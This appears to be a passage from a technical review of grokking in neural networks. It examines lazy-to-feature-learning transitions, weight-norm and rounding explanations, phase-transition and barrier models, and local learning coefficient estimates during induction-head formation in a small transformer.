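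Their main example is a two-layer network, with no circuits, that learns a quadratic function of D random inputs. Its initial features are about D/(2ε) times better at linear functions than at quadratic ones, where ε sets how strongly its neurons' activation function curves. While the network stays lazy, it needs on the order of D²/(2ε) examples to generalise. If it can learn features, about D may be enough. With D = 100 and ε = 0.5, and leaving out constants, that is 10,000 examples against 100. Grokking happens when the number of examples is between these extremes. The network first fits the training set partly with a linear function, which raises its test loss, and only later aligns its weights with the direction that determines the target.

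Kumar and colleagues control the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant lets the network fit the data with tiny changes to its weights, so its features hardly change and the delay is long. The delay vanishes when the constant is small, because the weights then have to change a lot and the network learns features from the start. Scaling the output also controlled the delay on images of handwritten digits and on the transformer task that Nanda and colleagues had used.

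They also trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It grokked while its weight norm increased, which contradicts any theory that requires the weights to shrink before the network generalises. They argue that large initial weights lengthen the delay in other experiments by making the network lazy.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that the change can be sharp. They consider networks that start with large weights, of scale α, and train with a small weight decay δ. At first the data hardly affect the overall direction of the weights, which simply shrink as αe^(−δt). They reach ordinary size when

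t = (1/δ) · ln α

Before then, the weights are so large that a slight change in their direction fits the training set, and the network is "lazy", meaning it behaves like a fixed-feature model. Afterwards it has to change its features. For any small fraction c, if α is large enough, the network is still lazy at (1 − c) times the transition time. By (1 + c) times the transition time, its weights have come close to a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for fitting the data with the smallest weights. The transition therefore takes up a smaller share of the run as α grows. The proof assumes infinitely small steps and smooth activations, which excludes ReLU.

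Their experiment on addition modulo 97 did use ReLU, and its timing roughly matches the formula. With a learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of 10⁻⁴, decay alone shrinks a weight by a factor of e every five million steps. The network had fitted its training questions after a million steps and generalised about ten million steps into the run. Larger initial weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump. Without weight decay, the network still generalised perfectly eventually, but gradually. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) similarly describes a fast approach to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift towards the feature-learning one. It also reports that the change is later and less sharp without weight decay.

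As in the deep linear networks, the size of the initial weights changes the delay without changing the λ of any solution. A defender of the complexity account could reply that a network with larger initial weights might memorise in a different region, with a different λ. To test this, one could train networks from several initial scales, estimate the LLC on the plateau and after grokking, and check whether the delay varies with the difference in λ or with the initial scale.

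Lyu and colleagues also showed that the late change can raise or lower test accuracy, depending on the task. In one linear classification task, only three of each example's 100,000 inputs mattered, and the network trained on 256 examples. Its early solution would need on the order of 300,000 examples to generalise, but its late solution, which favours using few inputs, needs on the order of 100, so the network grokked. In another task, designed to suit the early solution but not the late one, the network reached 100 per cent test accuracy, then fell to nearly 50 per cent, or chance level, after much more training. They call this "misgrokking".

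Misgrokking would be a good test of the basin account, which links the fall in λ to better generalisation. If the estimated LLC falls when accuracy collapses, a falling LLC marks only the move to the late solution. If it rises, the LLC has tracked generalisation even where the usual link between generalisation and small weights fails. That result would support the basin account much more strongly than another ordinary grokking curve would.

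Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, develops a theory that divides a two-layer network's training on the same kind of task into three stages. First, the output layer fits the training answers using the hidden layer's random features. Then the gradient reaching the hidden layer begins to carry information about the answers, and each hidden neuron learns a feature independently. Finally, the neurons interact, and the gradient concentrates on features the network has not yet learned.

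In the middle stage, training moves each neuron's weights uphill on an energy function that measures how well the neuron's activity lines up with the correct answers. For addition modulo an odd number, with neurons that square their input, the weights at every local maximum form a wave of a single frequency. This result derives, for a simpler network, the kind of feature that Nanda and colleagues found by inspection. Whether the maxima that generalise remain depends on the data. With too few training questions, the energy function has other maxima, and neurons that reach them memorise the training answers.

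Tian's formula for the delay involves weight decay. Once the output layer has fitted the training answers, the gradient reaching the hidden layer is roughly proportional to the weight decay. In an experiment on addition modulo 71, a network with a weight decay of 0.0002 grokked and one with none did not. This seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' result, but the size of each network relative to its training set probably explains the difference. Tian's network has 2,048 hidden neurons for 2,016 training questions, so its output layer can fit the answers exactly and leave no error to learn from. Kumar and colleagues' network has 100 neurons for about 476 questions. Its output layer can't fit them all using fixed features, and the remaining error keeps changing the hidden weights.

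Cullen and colleagues use almost the same network as Tian and adopt the staged picture in their analysis, so here the gradual account describes the dynamics that the basin account doesn't specify. It also explains some changes in timing that λ can't. Tian found that setting the output layer to zero at the start, which makes the early gradient more informative, speeds up feature learning by up to ten times in deeper networks. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should solve linear models of training first, treats grokking as what happens when a network starts out too lazy.

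### Hidden progress, and a rounding error

A long plateau followed by a sudden drop could also come from blind search, in which noise changes the network at random until it happens to find the solution. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) examined this possibility for sparse parities, where the label depends only on whether an odd number of certain bits are on, for example three bits out of 50. There are 19,600 ways to choose three bits, and any two of the right ones alone give no information about the label. Several kinds of network learned such tasks abruptly, after a number of steps roughly in line with what a blind search would need.

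The number of steps therefore can't settle the matter. Barak and colleagues' mathematical analysis gives better evidence, showing that the gradient is slightly larger for the relevant bits than for the others and that SGD steadily amplifies the difference. The network makes continual progress that doesn't appear in its loss or error. This contradicts any version of the basin account in which the network makes no progress until a lucky fluctuation occurs, but not one that only compares the complexity of the two solutions.

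To tell steady growth from blind search in other tasks, researchers can stop a run halfway through its plateau and continue it many times, each with a different order of batches. The average remaining wait should be as long as it was at the start if the network is searching blindly, and about half as long if it has been making steady progress.

Some of the delay may come from rounding error rather than learning. Prieto and colleagues, in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), point to the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1 plus anything below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ rounds to 1. When the right answer's logit exceeds all the others by about 17, its probability therefore rounds to exactly 1 and the computed loss on that question is exactly zero. The part of the gradient that would raise this logit further is then zero too,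 and training can stall before the network generalises. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

With a more stable replacement for the softmax, networks grokked on the standard tasks without any regularisation, and the weight norm didn't fall rapidly as it usually does. So when a network fails to grok without weight decay, as Nanda and colleagues' did, the reason may be partly numerical. Weight decay would then help by keeping the logits small enough to limit rounding errors. Rounding can't be the whole cause of grokking, because the networks of Kumar, Tian and Cullen grok when trained on squared error, which doesn't use a softmax. Repeating a stalled run at higher precision would test for a rounding problem without changing the mathematical landscape. If the run then groks, the difference in λ between the two solutions can't explain why it stalled.

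### Is the shrinking of the weights a cause?

Much of the more recent work is about whether the fall in the weight norm causes grokking or only accompanies it. Researchers have to answer the same question about the fall in complexity, and the weight-norm experiments can be adapted to it quite well.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked the norm in 20 training configurations. In all 14 that had a real delay between memorisation and generalisation, the norm was lower at generalisation, with a median of 0.42 times its value at memorisation. The norm at memorisation didn't predict the length of the delay, but the rate at which the norm fell did. This fits Lyu and colleagues' formula, in which the delay depends only logarithmically on the initial scale but is inversely proportional to weight decay. With only 14 runs, though, the true correlation between the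 norm at memorisation and the delay could be moderate even though the measured one was close to zero.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width grokked at similar norms, with a standard deviation of 14.5 per cent of the mean. Changing the activation function altered how quickly weight decay brought the norm down, but not the level at which the network generalised. Lyu and colleagues point out that scaling all the weights of a ReLU network without biases up or down leaves its classifications unchanged, so it can represent the same classifiers at every norm. The level must therefore depend on how training changes the weights, rather than marking a norm below which the generalising solution first becomes available.

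*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) objects that earlier threshold studies only observed the norm and never held it fixed. It argues that the norm has a causal role, but also lists contrary evidence, including a study by Golechha in which networks grokked on digit images and film reviews while their norms increased. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites the same kind of result and concludes that a falling norm is neither necessary for grokking nor a reliable sign of it. These counterexamples seem to rule out the norm as a universal cause. Shrinking weights may still control the delay in networks with weight decay, as Varma and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues claim.

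Two other studies come closer to measuring complexity, and they appear to disagree. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracks spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a network's internal activity spreads over different directions. In a norm-matched comparison of 30 runs, it reports that a collapse in this entropy, not a change in the norm, comes just before generalisation. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tracks the rank of the network's weights and finds that compression comes after grokking, in both a transformer and a simpler network. Because the studies measure different quantities, they could both be right. A network might concentrate its activity in a few directions first and shed the unused weights later, much as circuit formation precedes cleanup in Nanda and colleagues' account.

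*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* also reports an intervention, in which a network had to use low-rank weights from the start. If compression drives grokking, this network should have generalised sooner, but it didn't. Rank isn't λ, and the constraint may remove routes that training would otherwise use. But a low-rank matrix has fewer free parameters, so imposing one is close to lowering the network's complexity directly.

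## Grokking as a physical phase transition: system size, barriers and waiting times

Several researchers who study grokking call it a phase transition, and some have tested whether it is one in the strict sense used in physics.

### More than a steep curve

Such a test, which physicists call finite-size scaling, compares systems of the same kind at different sizes. It needs an order parameter, a quantity with clearly different values on the two sides of the change, such as density for water and steam. Experimenters measure it while varying a control variable, such as temperature, at several system sizes. If there is a transition, the change in the order parameter gets sharper as the system grows, and its location settles at one value of the control variable. If the change keeps a finite width however large the system gets, it is a smooth crossover.

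In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. Two distinct states exist near the transition, and the favoured one changes as the system crosses it. The states can therefore coexist, like ice in water, and a system can get stuck in the less favoured one. In a continuous transition, the order parameter changes without a jump. For example, a magnet's magnetisation falls smoothly to zero as it is heated to a critical temperature, and its fluctuations become very large near that temperature.

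Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, explain why transitions are sharper in larger systems. In a system of size d, the probability that the order parameter has the value Φ is roughly proportional to exp(−d·S(Φ)), where S doesn't depend on d. If two states differ by 0.01 in S, the odds between them are 2.7 to 1 at size 100 and about 22,000 to 1 at size 1,000. A small change in the control variable that reverses this difference would move the larger system almost entirely from one state to the other, but would affect the smaller one much less.

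### A boundary shared by many primes

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this test to modular addition. They used the modulus p as the system size, because making a network wider or deeper would change the model. Their control variable was the fraction of the p² possible sums that the network trained on. Every network was a two-layer transformer of width 128.

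Their order parameter measures how concentrated the network's internal activity is. They gave each network questions from outside the training set and measured how much of the variance in its hidden activity lay in each direction. The order parameter is the logarithm of the ratio between the share in the top five directions and the share in all the others. It is 0 if the two shares are equal and about 4.6 if the top five directions have 99 per cent of the variance.

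Bi and colleagues trained 6,500 networks on addition, using 13 primes from 53 to 251, 10 training fractions, and 50 random starts for each combination. They then ran a denser grid near the apparent boundary, with six primes up to 397 and 11 training fractions from 0.36 to 0.46. As the prime p grew, the order parameter rose more steeply and the location of the rise stabilized.

To locate the boundary, they used a ratio that physicists call the Binder cumulant. If m is the order parameter and the angle brackets are averages over the 50 runs, the ratio is

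U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

At a transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at the same value of the control variable. They crossed near a training fraction of 0.39 on the first grid, with a spread of 0.057, and near 0.418 on the denser grid, with a spread of 0.019. Neither crossing drifted significantly with p. The two locations differ by more than the denser grid's spread, but some disagreement is expected because the first grid had no training fractions between 0.40 and 0.50.

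Bi and colleagues then tested for a crossover. Runs with the same p and training fraction differ most near the boundary, and at a true transition the peak in their variance should keep growing with p. They fitted this peak with a power law and with a curve proportional to 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. The power law's AIC was lower by 11.4 on the first grid and by 16.8 on the denser one. Taken at face value, a difference of 16.8 makes the power law about 4,400 times as well supported.

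This is strong evidence against that levelling-off curve, but the denser grid has only six primes. The curve also bends downwards everywhere, so a peak that grew faster and faster up to p = 400 and levelled off later would still look more like a power law than like this curve. Bi and colleagues accept that they tested one simple alternative rather than every possible crossover.

Bi and colleagues leave open whether the transition is first-order or continuous. On the first grid, the lowest value of U extrapolates to about 0 for very large p, which suggests a continuous transition. On the denser grid it extrapolates to −0.67, which suggests a first-order one. But a first-order transition should split the 50 runs near the boundary into two clusters, and they form only one. A single outlying run can also make U negative, because U depends on fourth powers of m. If 49 runs have m = 1 and one has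 m = 5, U is −1.05, and without that one run it is 0.67. Bi and colleagues also tried to estimate critical exponents, the numbers that classify continuous transitions, but one of their estimates ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which sizes they compared.

The length of training may also affect the boundary. Each run lasted at most 40,000 steps, and Power and colleagues had already found that networks with less data take longer to generalise. The boundary may therefore partly mark the fraction below which networks need more than 40,000 steps. With batches of 512 and a training fraction of 0.4, 40,000 steps amount to about 18,000 passes through the data for p = 53 but only about 325 for p = 397. Training for twice as long would show whether the crossing moves. Its location depends on more than the task, since Nanda and colleagues' transformer generalised from 30 per cent of the questions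 at p = 113.

This is still the best evidence that grokking has something in common with a physical transition. But a boundary in the training fraction separates networks that end up with different internal structure, which doesn't show that any one network changes abruptly during training. Bi and colleagues also didn't measure complexity, and concentrated activity isn't the same as a low λ.

### A first-order transition in theory

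Rubin and colleagues predicted a first-order transition mathematically and then looked for it in trained networks. They trained networks with one hidden layer using Langevin dynamics until the weights settled into the Bayesian posterior. In their main test, the network learned a function that depends on a single direction in its input. The function is mostly linear in that direction, with a smaller cubic part.

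The order parameter is how far a hidden neuron's incoming weights point along that direction. The transition depends on one combination of settings:

u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN)

Here n is the number of training examples, d the number of inputs and N the number of hidden neurons. σ² is the noise level, and σₐ² sets the typical size of the output weights. When u is below about 30.2, every neuron's overlap with the special direction fluctuates around zero. Above that value, some neurons move to an overlap near 1 or −1, while the others still fluctuate around zero. Rubin and colleagues compare these specialised neurons to droplets forming in vapour.

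With 3,000 examples, 150 inputs, 700 neurons and σₐ² = 8/700, u is about 0.98/σ⁴, so the transition should come when σ² falls to about 0.18. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several scales and found a change near that value. The change became sharper as the system grew. The networks began to learn the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas a network with fixed random features would need about half a million.

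This is a Bayesian phase transition, and it sharpens as the system grows, as a phase transition should. Its connection with λ is less clear, because Watanabe's formula assumes a fixed model and a growing dataset, while Rubin and colleagues increase the amount of data, the input dimension and the width of the hidden layer together. They also don't calculate λ on either side of the transition.

They also applied the theory to modular addition, where they solved the equations numerically instead of training networks. For p = 401 and 1,000 neurons, the mixture of specialised and unspecialised neurons begins when σ² falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and the network's error falls by 30 per cent between those values. The training set in this calculation contains every question, so there are no unseen questions. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation removes the gap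 between training and test performance. The theory also describes only networks that have settled, so it can't predict how long a network spends on the plateau.

### Grokking as slow relaxation

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) argues that grokking resembles the slow relaxation of a glass, not a first-order transition. A liquid that cools too fast becomes a glass because its molecules nearly stop moving before they reach their preferred arrangement. They then approach it very slowly. In this comparison, the training loss corresponds to energy and memorising corresponds to fast cooling.

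To test the comparison, they measured entropy, the logarithm of the volume of parameter space with a given training loss and test accuracy. They used a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 67, with half the questions for training. Their sampler steers away from combinations of loss and accuracy that it has already visited often, so it also reaches rare ones. For addition, the sampling took 60 million updates, or about 6,000 GPU hours at the rate they report.

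They found no dip in entropy between memorising and generalising at low training loss, and so no barrier on that route. The generalising parameters took up the most volume, but networks trained with AdamW, a widely used optimiser with weight decay, reached them only late. The pattern was similar when the rule was x² + y. For the more complicated rule x³ + xy² + y, which the network couldn't learn, even the parameters in the region of greatest volume did not generalise.

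The result for addition supports part of the complexity account, since the theory predicts that the posterior puts more probability on the larger of two regions that fit equally well. But a larger volume at one level of loss doesn't imply a lower λ, because λ is roughly the slope of entropy against the logarithm of the loss. Comparing this slope at low and high test accuracy would test the claim about λ without the usual estimator.

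Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that their results overturn Rubin and colleagues' conclusion. They sorted parameters only by loss and accuracy, which wouldn't reveal a barrier between two regions with similar values of both. They also report that the most likely test accuracy changes continuously with training loss. This is weak evidence against a first-order transition at a single value of p, because even a system with such a transition changes smoothly when it is finite. They did compare several network widths, but only with the weight norm fixed at 30, a setting that largely removes grokking.

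The two theories also explain different things. Rubin and colleagues calculate which state a network settles into as the noise or the amount of data changes, while the glass account concerns how slowly it settles. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) similarly suggests that accounts of grokking in general may describe different aspects of one process. Bi and colleagues think their shared boundary fits a transition better than general slowness, but they compared networks late in training, so their result provides little evidence about how quickly networks settle.

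Zhang and colleagues built an optimiser, WanD, that adds noise and pushes the network away from levels of training loss where it has already spent long. On addition, the network generalised after about 2,000 steps with almost no delay, while its weight norm rose to about 175. WanD is sensitive to its settings and unstable near generalisation, and they tested it only on arithmetic. Still, both the optimiser and the size of the initial weights change the delay without changing the λ of any solution.

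### Waiting at a barrier

If a barrier does separate memorising from generalising, a network has to wait for noise to carry it across. Chemists have long used a formula for such waits:

τ = τ₀ · e^(ΔE/T)

ΔE is the height of the barrier, T is the strength of the noise, and τ₀ is the typical wait without a barrier. The barrier makes the wait about 150 times longer if ΔE/T is 5, and about 22,000 times longer if ΔE/T is 10. Halving the noise squares this factor. In SGD, the noise strength is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so the logarithm of the waiting time should rise linearly with the ratio of batch size to learning rate.

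Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) tested this in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, using a deep linear network with three weight matrices and two modes to learn, of strength 0.9 and 0.8. With at least three matrices, a penalty on large weights can create barriers to higher rank, so the network can get trapped with one mode still unlearned.

Networks that started from random weights didn't get trapped and learned both modes in about 10 epochs. Ersoy and Wiesner therefore trapped networks deliberately, by first training them with a penalty too strong for them to retain the second mode and then reducing it. These networks went about 5,500 epochs before suddenly learning the second mode. Networks that started with neither mode took more than 10,000 epochs to learn both.

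Ersoy and Wiesner then measured waiting times at five learning rates, with 50 runs at each and a fixed batch size of 64. The logarithm of the wait followed the predicted straight line with an R² of 0.991, where 1 would be a perfect fit. This is limited evidence of a barrier, because the same five learning rates would still give an R² of 0.91 if there were no barrier and the wait were proportional to one over the learning rate.

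There is also a problem with the barrier itself. With their main penalty strength of 0.32, their equations give the extra loss from representing the second mode at strength a as

E(a) = a²/2 − 0.8a + 0.48a^(2/3)

This rises from 0 to a peak of about 0.028 at a = 0.093, then falls to a minimum of about 0.020 at a = 0.34. These values don't match the barrier of about 0.003 at a = 0.41 that Ersoy and Wiesner report. More importantly, the minimum is above zero, so the trapped state has the lower penalised loss, and the escape they describe as a move to the global minimum would lead to a worse solution. One figure caption gives the penalty as 0.03, which would make the two-mode solution better but leave almost no barrier. They also cite an earlier paper by Wang and Jacot on linear networks with this penalty, whose title describes jumps in the opposite direction, "one-way jumps from high to low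 rank".

In the experiment that most closely resembled grokking, they used only 25 training examples and a much weaker penalty. The test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply. But the batch size was 64, larger than the training set. Unless they drew examples with replacement, every step used all 25 examples, so there was no batch noise to carry the network over a barrier.

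Ersoy and Wiesner make three predictions about grokking more generally. It should happen in at most as many stages as there are features to learn, the waiting time before it should be longer in deeper networks, and that time should depend exponentially on the ratio of batch size to learning rate. They haven't tested these predictions on the standard grokking tasks, and their evidence for nonlinear networks is that similar transitions occur when the penalty changes. They also didn't measure λ.

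A delay can follow a simple law without any barrier. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose that weight decay shrinks the weights from the size needed for memorising to the smaller size of the generalising solution. The delay is then proportional to

(1/γ) · log(V_mem / V_post)

where γ is the fraction by which the squared norm shrinks at each step, and V_mem and V_post are the squared norms when the network memorises and after it generalises. For plain SGD, γ is the learning rate times the weight decay. In one of their settings γ was 0.00141. Norm ratios between 7.5 and 28.5, the range they found, would then give delays of roughly 1,400 to 2,400 steps if the constant of proportionality is 1. This is the same kind of slow drift that *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* describes.

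Truong and colleagues tested the law in 293 runs. The delay varied inversely with weight decay (R² = 0.97) and learning rate (R² = 0.92), and it rose with the logarithm of the norm ratio. Predictions made at the moment of memorisation were off by 35 per cent on average. Truong and colleagues also claim to prove that grokking requires the norm to fall, but the proof covers only training with weight decay. It therefore doesn't conflict with the result from Kumar and colleagues, whose network grokked without weight decay while its norm rose.

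Changing the learning rate alone is a poor way to tell drift from escape, because both make the wait longer when the learning rate falls. Changing the batch size would be better. Suppose a barrier currently makes the wait 100 times longer:

| Change | Wait in steps, slow drift | Wait in steps, barrier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halve the learning rate | 2 times longer | 200 times longer |
| Double the batch size | about the same | 100 times longer |

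Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer without batch noise, and it still grokked. If it had needed noise to cross a barrier, it would never have grokked. Grokking therefore doesn't require barriers, though they might still matter in other networks.

### Can free energy predict the wait?

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Anish Lakkapragada tried to connect waiting times directly with singular learning theory. He hypothesized that the wait grows exponentially with the drop in free energy from the old solution to the new one. He estimated the free energy of each solution from its loss and estimated LLC.

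This borrows the chemists' formula but replaces the barrier with the difference between the endpoints. Suppose a pass separates a valley at height 10 from a lower valley at height 0. A traveller leaving the upper valley has to climb 2 if the pass is at height 12, and 20 if it is at height 30, but the drop between the valleys is 10 in both cases. The endpoints could therefore predict the wait only if larger drops happened to go with higher barriers. Lakkapragada lists estimating the barrier itself as future work.

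For modular addition, he trained 500 networks with p = 53, of which 168 grokked. Among those, he found a weak relationship (low R²) between waiting time and free-energy difference, which he described as consistent with the hypothesis. The direction of this relationship is hard to check. He defines the difference as the free energy before grokking minus the free energy after it, but also writes that it is negative, which would mean that free energy rises when the network groks. Leaving out the 332 networks that didn't grok is also a problem, because some of them may have needed a longer run.

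The estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC), λ, add more uncertainty. With n = 1,123 training questions, log n is about 7, so an error of 10 in λ changes the estimated free energy by about 70. The random walks used to estimate λ for these networks had only 500 steps.

Lakkapragada repeated the test on 60 of the toy autoencoders whose features form polygons. He smoothed each loss curve and counted a transition wherever the loss fell by at least 10 per cent of its total decrease over the run. The fitted line sloped upwards, whereas it had sloped downwards for modular addition. With a cruder detection method and no smoothing, it sloped downwards here too. He called the result inconclusive, which is fair because the direction of the slope depended on how he defined a transition.

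He also tested the estimator on linear networks with 100 inputs and outputs, for which λ is known exactly. The estimates followed the expected curve as the rank increased but were about 11 per cent too low at full rank. In nonlinear autoencoders, where there is no exact value for comparison, the estimates rose almost perfectly in line with the rank of the data.

The estimates for ordinary polynomials were more puzzling. A polynomial of degree k has k + 1 coefficients, and different coefficients always give different functions, so λ should be (k + 1)/2. Lakkapragada's estimates were lower, and fell further when he narrowed the interval of inputs around zero. He suggests that different polynomials can become the same function on a short interval, which would make the model singular, but two polynomials that agree on any interval, however short, have the same coefficients. At the highest degrees,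 close to 1,000, many polynomials do fit the same 500 training examples, but that can't explain the low estimates at lower degrees.

The sampler is a more likely cause, because it undercounts directions in which the loss curves gently. If the inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the coefficient of x¹⁰ has almost no effect on the output. With 500 examples and the pull γ = 1 that he used, that coefficient taken alone would add about 0.000004 to the estimate instead of 1/2. Narrower intervals reduce the curvature further, which fits the pattern he found. The fall in Cullen and colleagues' estimated LLC could have the same cause.

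## Induction heads in a small language model

Language models also change abruptly, and in one case researchers know which mechanism appears. Early in training, many transformers learn to reuse patterns from their input text, and at least in small models, a simple circuit does this. So we can check whether the estimated LLC changes when that circuit forms.

### The circuit and its sudden arrival

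A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token, the model's attention heads each give every earlier token a weight and copy information mostly from the tokens with the highest weights.

Suppose the text is "Dr Okafor phoned. Dr" and each word is one token. Two heads in successive layers can work together to predict "Okafor":

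1. At the first "Okafor", a previous-token head in the first layer attends to the token just before it and records that this token was "Dr".
2. At the second "Dr", an induction head in the second layer searches for a position with the record "preceded by Dr". It finds "Okafor" and makes that token more likely to come next.

This circuit works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, because it applies a rule instead of looking up memorised pairs. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't form it, because the induction head needs the output of the previous-token head in an earlier layer.

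Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tracked 34 transformers during training (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, most of this advantage appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The advantage was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) before this window and stayed near 0.4 afterwards. An advantage of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

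Induction heads formed in the same window, and the models' average loss briefly fell faster. Individual predictions changed in ways consistent with induction heads. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that each head could combine information about a token with information about the token before it, which previous-token heads normally do. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small attention-only models, deleting the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The evidence is weaker for large models, for which Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints and no deletion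 experiments. They acknowledge that something else, such as a general ability to combine layers, could have produced both changes.

They compare the change to ice melting, but they show a phase transition only in the sense of a steep curve. They didn't measure complexity.

### Five stages in one training run

Hoogland and colleagues measured effective complexity in an attention-only transformer, which lacks the layers of ordinary neurons that usually alternate with attention. The model had two layers with eight attention heads each, about 3.4 million parameters and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of text.

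Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout the run and looked for plateaus, where the estimate briefly stopped changing. They used these plateaus as the boundaries between stages, an idea borrowed from Bayesian phase transitions. They then looked for changes in the network's predictions and internal structure within each stage.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What the network learned |
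| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams: which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common n-grams: frequent sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

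The induction circuit forms over two stages rather than in a single jump in complexity. Its previous-token heads develop mainly while the estimate falls slightly, and its induction heads develop while the estimate rises moderately. These stages account for only 12 per cent of the run's net rise, while learning bigrams and common n-grams, which are much simpler skills, accounts for 85 per cent. This makes sense if λ measures how much information the weights have to hold, because a table of frequent phrases takes much more storage than a copying rule. The size of a change in the LLC is therefore a poor guide to how interesting the new ability is.

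The circuit also began to form before either of its stages. Hoogland and colleagues measured how strongly a second-layer head reads from the part of the network's internal activity that a first-layer head writes to. By this measure, the future induction heads began to connect with first-layer heads around step 900, near the start of LM2, but they didn't start to behave like induction heads until after step 8,500. These connections had therefore been developing for more than 7,000 steps before the ability appeared, much as Nanda and colleagues' modular addition circuit grew while the test loss was flat.

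LM3 is hard to reconcile with the strong claim, because loss and estimated LLC both fall. If the estimated change in LLC has the right sign and the constants don't reverse the order, Chen and colleagues' antecedent hypothesis rules out this kind of move. Hoogland and colleagues say that existing theories of development don't account for stages in which the LLC falls. They found more such stages in a transformer trained on linear regression.

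The stages with a rising LLC don't fit the formula well either. Without constants, the critical sample sizes for LM1, LM2 and LM4 are about 42, 81 and 99. These are in the right order but far too small, since the network had already trained on 90,000 passages by the end of LM1. The critical size for LM5 is about 14, which would put the last stage first. Wrong absolute values of λ could explain this, but then the numbers can't support the strong claim.

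### How much of the rise comes from the loss itself?

The estimated LLC is a multiple of the gap in loss between the checkpoint and the slightly altered copies of it that the sampler visits. The multiplier in these experiments was 21.7, so dividing each change in the LLC by 21.7 and adding the change in the checkpoint's loss gives the approximate change in the loss of the altered copies:

| Stage | Change in checkpoint's loss | Change in altered copies' loss |
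| --- | --- | --- |
| LM1 | −2.33 | −1.11 |
| LM2 | −1.22 | −0.18 |
| LM3 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| LM4 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| LM5 | −0.34 | −0.26 |

(The two losses come from different samples of text, so small differences mean little.)

In LM4, the network improved by 0.40 nats while the altered copies didn't improve at all. We would therefore expect the whole rise of 8.62 from any new skill that lowers the loss by 0.40 nats and that the sampler's noise destroys. This noise is fairly large, moving each weight by about 0.1 in either direction where the loss is flat. Over the whole run, the gap between the copies and the checkpoint grew by about 2.7 nats. λ is defined using parameters whose loss is only very slightly above the minimum, and the copies' loss is far higher than that.

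As in modular addition, a change in curvature can also change the estimate while λ stays the same. With the pull of γ = 100 used here, a direction needs a curvature of about 4.6 to contribute half of what it should to the estimate.

Still, the estimate provides information that the loss doesn't. The loss fell by similar amounts in LM4 and LM5, but only LM4's improvement depended on weights that the noise disrupted. In LM3, the altered copies improved more than the network did, so the falling loss can't explain the change in the LLC. LM3 is therefore the most informative stage, even though its LLC changed the least.

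### Are the stages real?

A researcher who draws boundaries from the LLC curve and then looks for something new in each interval will probably find it, since a language model is always learning something during training. Hoogland and colleagues didn't compare their boundaries with random ones or with ones from this network's loss curve. Their best evidence is that some changes begin or end near a boundary. For example, the network's predictions were closest to bigram statistics around step 900, which is also when information about a token's position started to matter.

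The boundaries on either side of LM3 are the most secure, because the smoothed LLC curve changes direction there. The other two are pauses in a rising curve. Finding a pause depends on the amount of smoothing, the spacing of the checkpoints and how flat the curve must be to count as a plateau. It also depends on whether you measure the slope per step or per logarithm of the step count, because that choice can move the flattest point of a rising curve, though not a peak or a trough. Hoogland and colleagues think their small vocabulary may have made the pause at the end of LM1 more prominent by making individual bigrams more frequent.

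They repeated the run with different random seeds and found stages LM1 to LM4 in all five runs, so the small fall in LM3 is unlikely to be just noise. In three runs, the method split LM5 into further stages, but they draw no conclusions from these because the late estimates are noisy.

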